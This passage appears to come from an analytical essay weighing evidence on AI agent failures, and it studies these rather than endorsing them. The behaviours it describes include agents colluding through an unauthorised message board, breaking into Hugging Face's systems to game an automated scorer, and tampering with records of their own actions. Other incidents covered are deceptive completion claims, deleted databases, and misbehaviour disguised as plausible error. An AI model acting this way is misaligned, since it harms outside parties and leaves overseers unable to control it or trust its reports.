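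Incidents outside ordinary scoring are harder to count. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and found elements of both in 25. It first collected the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They came from public documents, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests, according to a METR progress report (2026). The catalogue is good evidence that such failures occur, but it can't be used to estimate their share of all failures, because METR included only cases that were clearly against the user's intention.

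AISI reported the total number of runs, so its count can be turned into a rate. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 14 per cent, if the runs were independent. The actions were also clustered, since 19 actions spread at random across 122 runs would have affected about 18 runs, not 10. Self-conditioning could explain the clustering, but so could a persistent goal or an unusually difficult task.

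### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack.

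A working condition contributed to the incident, because OpenAI had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks. These agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. In this respect the incident resembles the experiments in which a permitted tool fails and the agent uses a forbidden one.

The impossible tasks don't explain what the agents did next. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents were trying to get the scorer to pass work that didn't deserve to pass. They realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and at least 20 per cent of those studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Whenever they gave a reason for the tampering, it was to fool the scorer, not people. This behaviour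 fits the definition of a payoff-tracking failure much better than that of a lapse or a misreading.

Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, which an incentive to raise their own scores can't explain. Wijk and colleagues attribute participation partly to a belief that the research would be broadly useful and partly to a general inclination to help other agents.

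The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and some of their evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, which can be misleading. To measure how much the impossible tasks mattered, OpenAI could rerun the test and let agents hand back such tasks without penalty, as Anthropic did in some of its reruns.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, but they weren't a representative sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never took part in the board, and those that did were often already looking for a way to cheat. Many were also copies of the same model reading the same messages, so 700 participants aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence. Whether the attack counts as one failure or 700 depends on whether we count incidents or agents.

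One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful for doing so. The reader may be right, but this simplifies only the account of where the goal came from. An agent that attacks an outside company to pass a test is still acting on an incentive, against its principal's intent.

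The goal may also come from training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A model rewarded for cheating during training might cheat later even on a task that offers little reward for it. An experimenter who varied only the current task's reward could then mistake a trained habit for an ordinary error.

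### Counting incidents from public posts

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for scheming outside laboratories. They collected 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or shock and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence.

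A post counted as an incident if it scored at least 5, meaning that scheming or a related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The prompt told the scoring model to choose the lower score when unsure between two, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. After removing duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and one scored 8. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold.

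The 698 cases include agents that openly acted against the user's wishes, so not all of them are scheming. Some may be accidents. One closely resembles the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, which probably began because compaction had lost an instruction. Another agent claimed to have saved files that were only in its context, and compaction then removed them. The study lists this as strategic deception, but it could be a false report of completion with no goal behind it. In several other cases, part of the evidence is that the agent confessed after the user confronted it, but an agent may confess because it tends to agree with the user.

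Classifying unclear cases as ordinary error lowers the count of payoff-tracking failures, but doesn't ensure that the cases still counted are genuine. Suppose 100 posts describe payoff-tracking failures and 900 describe similar-looking failures caused by working conditions. A cautious scorer correctly identifies 40 of the first group and wrongly counts 45 of the second as payoff-tracking. The resulting total of 85 is close to the true total of 100, but more than half of the counted cases are wrong.

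Selective reporting usually makes misconduct look more common, relative to ordinary errors, than it is. Suppose 1 per cent of all failures track a payoff, and users post one in 100 of these but only one in 10,000 ordinary errors. About half the failures on the site would then track a payoff. The count of misconduct can also be too low, because users can't post about deception they never discover, and companies often keep incidents confidential. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest. They may be right, but ordinary errors go unreported too, so misconduct doesn't necessarily make up a larger share of failures.

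The rise is hard to interpret without knowing how much people used agents. If they used agents 4.9 times as much in the last month as in the first, incidents would increase by the same factor even if the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. Better models, new kinds of agent and greater public interest could also have contributed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

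The study's data on severity give the sceptic some support. The more serious harms included deleted databases and a long service outage. According to the study, errors from limited ability, such as misreading an instruction, may explain these harms better than scheming does. Working conditions may therefore account for much of the severe harm users have reported, though they don't fully explain the attack on Hugging Face.

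### How the balance changes as models improve

Better models make fewer ordinary mistakes, which can raise the share of failures caused by payoffs even if the number of such failures stays the same. Suppose the disk agent fails because of its working conditions in 10 per cent of runs and because of a payoff in 0.5 per cent. Payoffs then account for about 5 per cent of its failures. If a better model cuts the failures caused by working conditions to 1 per cent of runs and the payoff rate stays at 0.5 per cent, payoffs account for 33 per cent. An investigator should then be less ready to assume that a failure is an ordinary error, even though the model cheats no more often than before.

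Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect limited ability to become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models get better at understanding complex tasks. It is harder to believe that a model misread a clear ban if it almost never misreads such bans elsewhere.

The shift will vary by condition. Larger models handle blank filler well, but even frontier models often fail when their instructions are incomplete. Developers also give better agents longer and harder jobs, which creates new chances for mistakes. The evidence, including AISI's study of 12 factors, doesn't show that payoffs already explain a growing share of failures across models.

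The causes of failures could also become harder to identify as models improve. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a competent misaligned model would probably misbehave where it could plausibly claim to have made a mistake. If investigators attribute every ambiguous case to working conditions, that misbehaviour would look like evidence for the sceptical claim.
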